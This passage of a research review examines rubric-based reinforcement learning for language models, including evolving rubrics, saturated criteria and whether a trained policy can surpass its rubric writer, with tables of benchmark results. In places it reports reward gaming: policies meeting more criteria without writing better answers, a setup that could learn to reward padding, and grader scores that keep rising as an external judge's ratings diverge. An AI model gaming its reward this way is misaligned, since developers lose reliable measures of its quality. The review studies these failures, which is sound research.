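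The rubric writer's reward has four equal parts. The writer earns more if its rubric spreads out the answers' scores, covers different topics, resembles the existing reference rubric, and helps the policy revise its answers to score better on that reference rubric. The first part encourages the writer to replace saturated criteria, and the last two are meant to keep it from inventing arbitrary distinctions.

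Ding and colleagues trained on 4,000 HealthBench conversations and tested on the 1,000 hardest ones, as well as on three benchmarks outside the training set. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B. The MT-Bench scores are out of 10 and the others are percentages.

| Training | HealthBench-Hard | Medical questions from Gunjal and colleagues | FollowBench | MT-Bench, first turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
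| None | 22.5 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 7.82 |
| Fixed reference rubrics | 27.8 | 42.2 | 32.5 | 6.04 |
| EvoRubrics | 36.6 | 60.5 | 53.9 | 7.74 |
| EvoRubrics without reference rubrics | 34.0 | 41.7 | 34.5 | 6.55 |

The full method did better than the fixed rubrics on all four tests. Its lead is large partly because the alternatives did badly with this policy. For example, the method by Rezaei and colleagues scored 8.0 on HealthBench-Hard here, far below the untrained model. With Qwen3-8B, that method scored 37.7, the fixed rubrics 38.3 and EvoRubrics 42.3. Ding and colleagues ran each experiment once, so one unstable run could account for much of the difference with the smaller model.

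Training the rubric writer explains only part of the gain. When Ding and colleagues froze the writer, its rubrics still produced a better policy than the reference rubrics did. The researchers suggest that rubrics suit the policy better when they come from its own base model. Averaging over several rubrics may also have helped, since a mistake in any one rubric has less influence on the reward.

### Does renewal remove the limit or move it?

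New criteria can make scores differ again, but the differences also have to reflect quality. *RuACT* tested this by comparing rewards with an independent judge's opinion of new answers. Splitting saturated criteria into child criteria raised the share of answer pairs with different rewards from 65.92% to 88.85%, and agreement with the judge from 57.74% to 60.77%. Shuffling the child criteria gave even more pairs different rewards (90.44%) but lowered agreement to 53.62%, so a developer who checked only whether rewards varied would have chosen the shuffled criteria.

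Whoever writes the new criteria has to know which differences between answers are improvements. If two answers to the bicarbonate question recommend different doses, comparing them reveals the disagreement but not which dose is right. If every answer contains the same mistake, comparing them won't reveal it.

The version of EvoRubrics without reference rubrics is the most direct evidence that renewing a rubric requires an outside standard. Its rubric writer earned rewards when its rubrics spread out the scores, covered different topics and helped the policy improve as measured by those same rubrics. Criteria that are easy to act on but unimportant can meet all these conditions. The policy gained 11.5 points on HealthBench-Hard, close to the full method's gain, but scored below the untrained model on the other three benchmarks. DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model, still decided which answers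 met the criteria, although Ding and colleagues describe this version as free of external supervision.

Even with the reference rubrics, the rubric writer's accuracy on RubricBench's preference pairs rose only from 48.9% to 51.9%, while the policy's HealthBench-Hard score rose from 22.5 to 36.6. The writer apparently learned to produce criteria that suited this policy and subject more than it learned to recognize better answers in general. Training eventually collapsed in the earlier bootstrapping experiment by Mei and colleagues, where the policy wrote its own rubrics.

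Changing the rubric also makes the training reward harder to interpret. The reward may fall because the policy got worse or because the new criteria are stricter, and it may rise because the new criteria are easier. Developers then need a fixed test that the rubric writer can't influence. Like a fixed rubric, that test can have omissions that go unnoticed.

Renewing the rubric therefore seems to remove the limit set by saturation and leave one that depends on the rubric writer's knowledge, the reference rubrics and the grader. It is uncertain how much the remaining limit depends on the writer. Rezaei and colleagues used o3-mini for all their new criteria, and Ding and colleagues always drew the writer from the policy's own base model. Neither group repeated its training with a stronger or weaker writer while keeping the policy, prompts and grader the same.

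## Can the policy exceed the rubric writer's own standard?

A policy trained on another model's rubrics could surpass that model in three senses. It could write better answers than the rubric writer would, meet the writer's criteria more fully than the writer's own answers do, or improve in ways the writer could not have named. A policy can do one of these without the others. For example, it can meet more criteria without writing better answers, as judges working without a rubric showed when they preferred an untrained model.

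### Why criteria can be easier to list than to meet

Suppose the model that writes a rubric can list ten requirements of a good answer, but its own answers meet each one only 80% of the time. If its failures are independent, only 11% of its answers meet all ten. Training a policy on those ten criteria might raise the rate for each to 95%, and under the same assumption 60% of the policy's answers would meet all ten. The policy would then meet the full rubric more often than the writer does, even though every requirement came from the writer. This is possible because the grader only has to recognize whether an answer meets each requirement, which is usually easier than writing an answer that meets all ten.

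The writer may also have better information when writing the rubric than it would when answering the prompt, for example from a reference answer or a search. Neither advantage guarantees that the criteria are correct.

*Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) measures how much better a model does when it can see the rubric. It tests four Qwen models on prompts from RubricHub, with and without the rubric, then trains each model separately with ordinary GRPO and with a method that needs no grader. The table shows the medical results, with the gains from training measured on new prompts without the rubric.

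| Model | Score without rubric | Score with rubric in the prompt | Gain from self-distillation | Gain from GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27.0 | 71.0 | +8.0 | +8.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.0 | 78.0 | +11.9 | +10.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 43.6 | 89.8 | +7.5 | +5.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.4 | 91.6 | +7.9 | +4.0 |

Even the smallest model could meet most of the criteria from much stronger rubric writers once it saw those criteria. Seeing the rubric added 31 to 35 points on scientific prompts. As in earlier tests, some of this increase is trivial because criteria can reveal the answer.

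Self-distillation, the grader-free method, uses this difference as a training signal, much as RuACT does for unreachable criteria. A frozen "teacher" copy of the model receives the whole rubric. The "student" copy receives only the prompt and is trained to predict each token of its own answer as the teacher would.

The student is trained to match the starting model with the rubric in its prompt, so even a perfect copy would do no better than that model. The students gained only 16% to 26% as much as the starting model did from seeing the rubric. This comparison is rough because the two sets of scores differ even for the same untrained model (33.0 and 25.1 for Qwen2.5-7B). Much of what a rubric reveals is specific to its prompt, so a student can't apply it to other questions.

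Self-distillation gained an average of 6.1 points across the medical tests, and GRPO gained 5.9. GRPO sometimes did better than self-distillation when the grader was stronger than GPT-4o-mini. These tests measure only how well a model meets criteria.

*Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026) applies the same idea to the rubric writer. The student writes a rubric from the question alone, while the teacher also sees a reference answer. The student can then learn to write rubrics it would not have written unaided, but the improvement depends on whoever wrote the reference answers.

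### Did a small policy overtake GPT-4.1?

Zhou and colleagues trained a Qwen3-30B-A3B policy that scored 61.1 on their HealthBench test, compared with 47.9 for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 wrote many of their training rubrics, but physicians wrote the medical ones. The result therefore shows that the policy outperformed a larger model, but not that it outperformed its rubric writers.

GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics for the writing and instruction-following tasks. The table also includes a version of the policy that Zhou and colleagues trained to imitate answers GPT-4.1 wrote with access to rubric criteria.

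| Test | Who wrote the training rubrics | GPT-4.1 | Policy before training | After rubric training | After imitating GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Physicians | 47.9 | 46.9 | 61.1 | 43.8 |
| WritingBench | GPT-4.1 | 69.0 | 78.1 | 79.2 | 66.4 |
| Creative Writing | GPT-4.1 | 79.0 | 74.4 | 74.3 | 62.7 |
| IFEval | GPT-4.1 | 87.0 | 83.0 | 84.5 | 83.1 |
| IFBench | GPT-4.1 | 37.2 | 31.9 | 32.1 | 30.2 |

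On WritingBench, the policy already led GPT-4.1 by 9.1 points before training, so the rubrics explain little of its final lead. Training raised its score there by 1.1 points and lowered its Creative Writing score by 0.1. Changes this small could easily be chance, so they can't show whether the policy learned to exceed GPT-4.1 or reached a limit set by it. A policy may also stay at 74 on a writing test because of its own capacity, the training prompts or how the judge scores.

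The WritingBench result counts against one version of the ceiling claim. If a rubric could teach only its writer's level of performance, GPT-4.1's rubrics should have pulled the policy down toward GPT-4.1's score of 69. Imitating GPT-4.1's answers did lower the policy's score, to 66.4. But GPT-4.1's level can't be the whole reason, because imitation also lowered the Creative Writing score by 11.7 points, and GPT-4.1 was better than the policy on that test.

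Weaker policies had more to learn from GPT-4.1's answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 45.2 to 62.8 on WritingBench by imitating them, but only to 56.1 through rubric training. Imitation followed by rubric training brought it to 67.0, still below GPT-4.1. On these four writing and instruction-following tests, no policy that started below GPT-4.1 finished above it.

### Research plans that beat the writer's own

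Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) offer a closer test of whether a policy can meet criteria more fully than their writer does, in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. They trained models to write research plans given only a research goal. Llama-4-Maverick extracted each goal from a published paper, along with a rubric for judging plans and a reference plan. Claude-4-Sonnet then cut each rubric from 15 criteria to 10 and chose the best of up to three examples per paper.

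A frozen model graded the plans. In the main runs, this was the policy before training, Qwen3-30B-A3B. The grader was given the rubric and a reference plan, and it credited a criterion only if the relevant part of the graded plan also followed seven general guidelines, such as having no overlooked flaws and using effort efficiently. Goel and colleagues based these guidelines on known weaknesses of model-written research ideas and on earlier rubric benchmarks, so the grading standard did not come from Llama-4-Maverick alone.

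They developed the method on a smaller policy, Qwen3-4B. The table shows what share of the criteria its plans met, according to Claude-4-Sonnet.

| Source of the plans | Criteria met |
|---|---|
| Llama-4-Maverick's reference plans | 24.1% |
| Untrained policy | 12.0% |
| Policy trained to imitate the reference plans | 3.4% |
| Rubric training, 4B grader, with drift penalty | 21.7% |
| Rubric training, 30B grader, with drift penalty | 23.3% |
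| Rubric training, 30B grader, no drift penalty | 29.7% |

The best policy's plans met more of the criteria than those of Llama-4-Maverick, the model that wrote the criteria. Llama-4-Maverick could read both the paper and the rubric while writing its plans, and the selection of examples favored cases in which its plans scored well. Still, its plans were a weak standard, since Goel and colleagues found that they left out many important details and were often vague summaries. The result shows that a policy can exceed a rubric writer's actual answers, but not that it can exceed the best answers the writer could produce with more effort.

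Whether the policy surpassed the rubric writer also depended on how the researchers trained it. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy, it reached 23.3%, just short of the reference plans. Removing the penalty added 6.4 points with the same rubrics and grader. Someone who tried only the first setting might have attributed the shortfall to the rubric writer instead of the training algorithm.

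Goel and colleagues then asked 25 machine learning experts to compare plans from the larger policy before and after training. Three experts compared the plans for each of 100 research goals, with 45 minutes set aside for each comparison. The table shows how often they preferred the trained policy's plans.

| Question | Trained policy preferred |
|---|---|
| Overall usefulness | 70.0% |
| Meets the goal's requirements | 77.1% |
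| Soundness | 72.5% |
| Likely research outcomes | 73.4% |
| Clarity about what to do | 43.7% |
| Feasibility | 36.4% |

The experts' average overall rating rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10, and they rated 84% of the rubric criteria as necessary for a good plan. The rise in expert ratings is much better evidence of real improvement than a higher rubric score, but the experts compared the policy's plans only with those of an earlier version, not with Llama-4-Maverick's.

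The experts preferred the trained model, whereas the rubric-free judges in the medical experiments preferred the untrained one. This may be because Goel and colleagues penalized plans longer than 750 words, used guidelines that covered some general faults, and stopped training early. They used the version from step 100 because, after about 120 steps, the policy's scores from its own grader kept rising while those from Claude-4-Sonnet began to diverge.

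The lower feasibility ratings show that listing a quality in the guidelines doesn't guarantee progress on it. Efficient use of effort was one of the seven guidelines, but the grader judged it inaccurately, rating it as improving when Claude-4-Sonnet's ratings showed a decline.

In these experiments a model graded its own successor, but another model supplied the criteria. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) also uses the policy as its own grader and reports better performance on hard tasks. Physicians wrote its HealthBench rubrics, so it doesn't test whether a policy can set its own standard.

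### When the policy writes its own rubrics

Training a model on rubrics it wrote itself tests whether a policy can exceed its rubric writer. If a policy never could, this training should achieve nothing. *EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes this test as a baseline. Qwen3-8B wrote all the rubrics before training and was then trained on them. In the full EvoRubric method, the policy also learns to write new criteria as it trains. The table shows average scores, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge.

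| Test | Before training | Own fixed rubrics | EvoRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 34.2 | 38.9 | 45.1 |
| LLMEval-Med | 49.3 | 53.0 | 53.8 |
| WritingBench | 61.0 | 65.1 | 67.6 |
| Creative Writing | 41.1 | 41.8 | 45.9 |
| ResearchQA | 56.0 | 65.8 | 69.0 |
| Average | 48.3 | 52.9 | 56.3 |

With fixed rubrics, the policy ended 4.6 points above the model that wrote them. Qwen3-14B gained 4.5 points in the same way. These averages cover three training runs, so they are more reliable than most results on rubric quality. Only the 0.7-point gain on Creative Writing is small enough to be chance. The judge came from a different model family than the policy and the training grader, and the benchmarks supplied their own criteria.

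However, the grader was gpt-oss-120B, a much larger model than the policy. If Qwen3-8B writes that an answer should "recommend appropriate treatment", the grader has to determine which treatment is appropriate. The policy can then learn medical facts that the rubrics don't contain. This experiment shows that the policy can exceed the rubric writer, but not that it can exceed the writer and grader combined.

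*EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the one behind RubricHub, used a grader with only 1.7 billion parameters. It trained Qwen3-8B on about 271,000 general prompts and tested it on twelve benchmarks, many of which have answers that a program can check.

| Source of the rubrics | Average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, without training as a rubric writer | 67.5% |
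| Qwen3-8B, trained as a rubric writer alongside the policy | 69.3% |

The policy did slightly better with its own rubrics than with GPT-4.1's, though the 0.8-point difference may be chance. This fits Gunjal and colleagues' finding that even a Qwen-7B rubric writer did about as well as larger ones. The figures compare sources of rubrics, so they don't show how much each policy improved from its starting point.

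EvoLM's trained rubric writer learned to put expected intermediate results into the criteria, so the small grader only had to check whether an answer contained them. The reward therefore depends heavily on whether the writer solved the problem correctly.

Li and colleagues describe the method as needing no outside supervision. The rubric writer learns from pairs of the policy's own answers in which one answer is presumed better. In some pairs, the preferred answer comes from later in training. In others, the worse answer responds to a slightly different question, or the better one comes from a policy that was given a rubric. Presuming that later answers are better is risky. If the policy has started to pad its answers, the padded answers will be the preferred ones, and the rubric writer would then learn criteria that reward padding.

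Such gains can also level off. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with EvoLM's procedure for 1,000 steps. Its average score on five benchmarks was 60.8 at step 500 and 61.0 at step 1,000. The share of groups in which every answer earned the same reward rose from 27% at step 600 to 44% at step 1,000.

Their remedy trains the rubric writer on cases where different answers receive nearly the same reward. A new rubric gets a higher reward if it widens the score gap between two such answers without reversing their order. The paper reports better results than the strongest fixed schedule on all eight of its tasks. But the order to preserve comes from the old rubric, which barely separated the answers, or from a fixed rule if their scores were tied. The method can sharpen a distinction the writer already makes, but it cannot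 detect when that distinction is backward.

The multiple-choice gains in Mei and colleagues' bootstrapping experiments also came from self-written rubrics. After three rounds, the policy had gained 5.0 points on GPQA, 4.2 on MMLU-Pro and 3.5 on MMLU. A grader's preference for a certain style can't explain these gains, but the policy's searches could have supplied facts that the starting model lacked.

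A gain from self-written rubrics might also have nothing to do with their content, since Qwen models have sometimes improved with random rewards. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) tests this by replacing the rubric scores with random numbers between 0 and 1. The model's accuracy rose steadily when its reasoning earned rewards only from self-written rubrics. With random scores, accuracy did not improve, and it dropped suddenly after about 200 steps. Guan and colleagues point out that this method trains its rubric writer using the correctness of final answers, so an answer key may still have influenced the rubrics even though the policy earned no direct reward for correct answers.

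Without an outside standard, self-training can go wrong in ways its own scores don't show, as happened when EvoRubrics had no reference rubrics. Ding and colleagues warn that a policy and rubric writer built from the same model may amplify their shared biases.

### Could the policy improve in ways the writer couldn't name?

If the rubric writer doesn't know that D matters, the rubric won't directly reward the policy for producing ABCD rather than ABC. But D can still become more common in the policy's outputs if it helps the policy meet the listed criteria.

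The formula for the optimal policy in the previous section makes this precise. Let $D$ be 1 if an answer has the unlisted quality and 0 if not, and let $\eta = 1/\beta$ measure how strongly training favors high rewards. If all the weights are positive and add up to 1, then

$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\,\mathbb{E}[D] = \operatorname{Cov}(D,R) = \sum_k w_k \operatorname{Cov}(D,g_k)$$

The unlisted quality becomes more common as long as it tends to accompany the listed ones. In the four-answer example, the covariance between D and the reward is 0.09 when the rubric includes D and 0.04 when it doesn't. Under the rubric without D, the covariance falls to zero once the policy writes only ABC and ABCD.

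This formula does not require the writer to understand D, so the policy could in principle improve in ways the writer couldn't name. Such improvement would be an accidental by-product, though, and the same mechanism makes qualities that conflict with the listed ones less common.

Zhou and colleagues provide an example of both effects. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct only on medical conversations and then tested it on other tasks.

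| Test | Before training | Medical rubrics only | Rubrics for the tested subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| WritingBench | 45.2 | 55.8 | 56.1 |
| Creative Writing | 37.4 | 35.1 | 38.6 |
| IFEval | 71.0 | 68.0 | 75.3 |
| IFBench | 26.8 | 27.2 | 31.0 |

Training on medical rubrics raised the WritingBench score almost as much as training on GPT-4.1's writing rubrics did. The policy must have learned something general, such as how to organize a full answer, or perhaps a style that the judge liked. But it got worse on Creative Writing and IFEval. The WritingBench gain involves qualities that the medical rubrics were not written to teach, but physicians could surely have named many of them.

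Goel and colleagues found broader transfer. Their policy trained on medical research goals improved by 15% on machine learning goals and by 17.5% on goals from recent preprints in other fields, relative to the starting model. It also did better on the preprint goals than a policy trained on preprint goals. But the same seven guidelines applied in every field, so the policy may simply have learned to follow them.

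Unusual answers do not establish a new ability either. Zhou and colleagues looked for test answers to which their trained policy assigned a much higher probability than the starting model did. With RuscaRL, 321 answers had an average probability ratio above 2 per token, compared with 45 for ordinary GRPO. Some of the most unusual answers scored far better than the starting model's, but the second most unusual scored no better. The policy also received physicians' criteria as hints during training, so its new behavior may have come directly from them.

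In a convincing test, researchers would first ask the rubric writer, separately from the training rubrics, to list everything that makes an answer good and to choose between answers that differ in a particular quality. If the writer neither lists that quality nor prefers answers that have it, independent experts could check whether it becomes more common during training. They would need to judge answers from the writer and from the policy before and after training, without knowing the source of each answer. A second policy trained on random scores would show whether the rubrics caused the change. The expert study by Goel and colleagues comes closest to this design, but it has no answers from the rubric writer and no random-score control, and its experts judged qualities that the rubrics and guidelines already covered.
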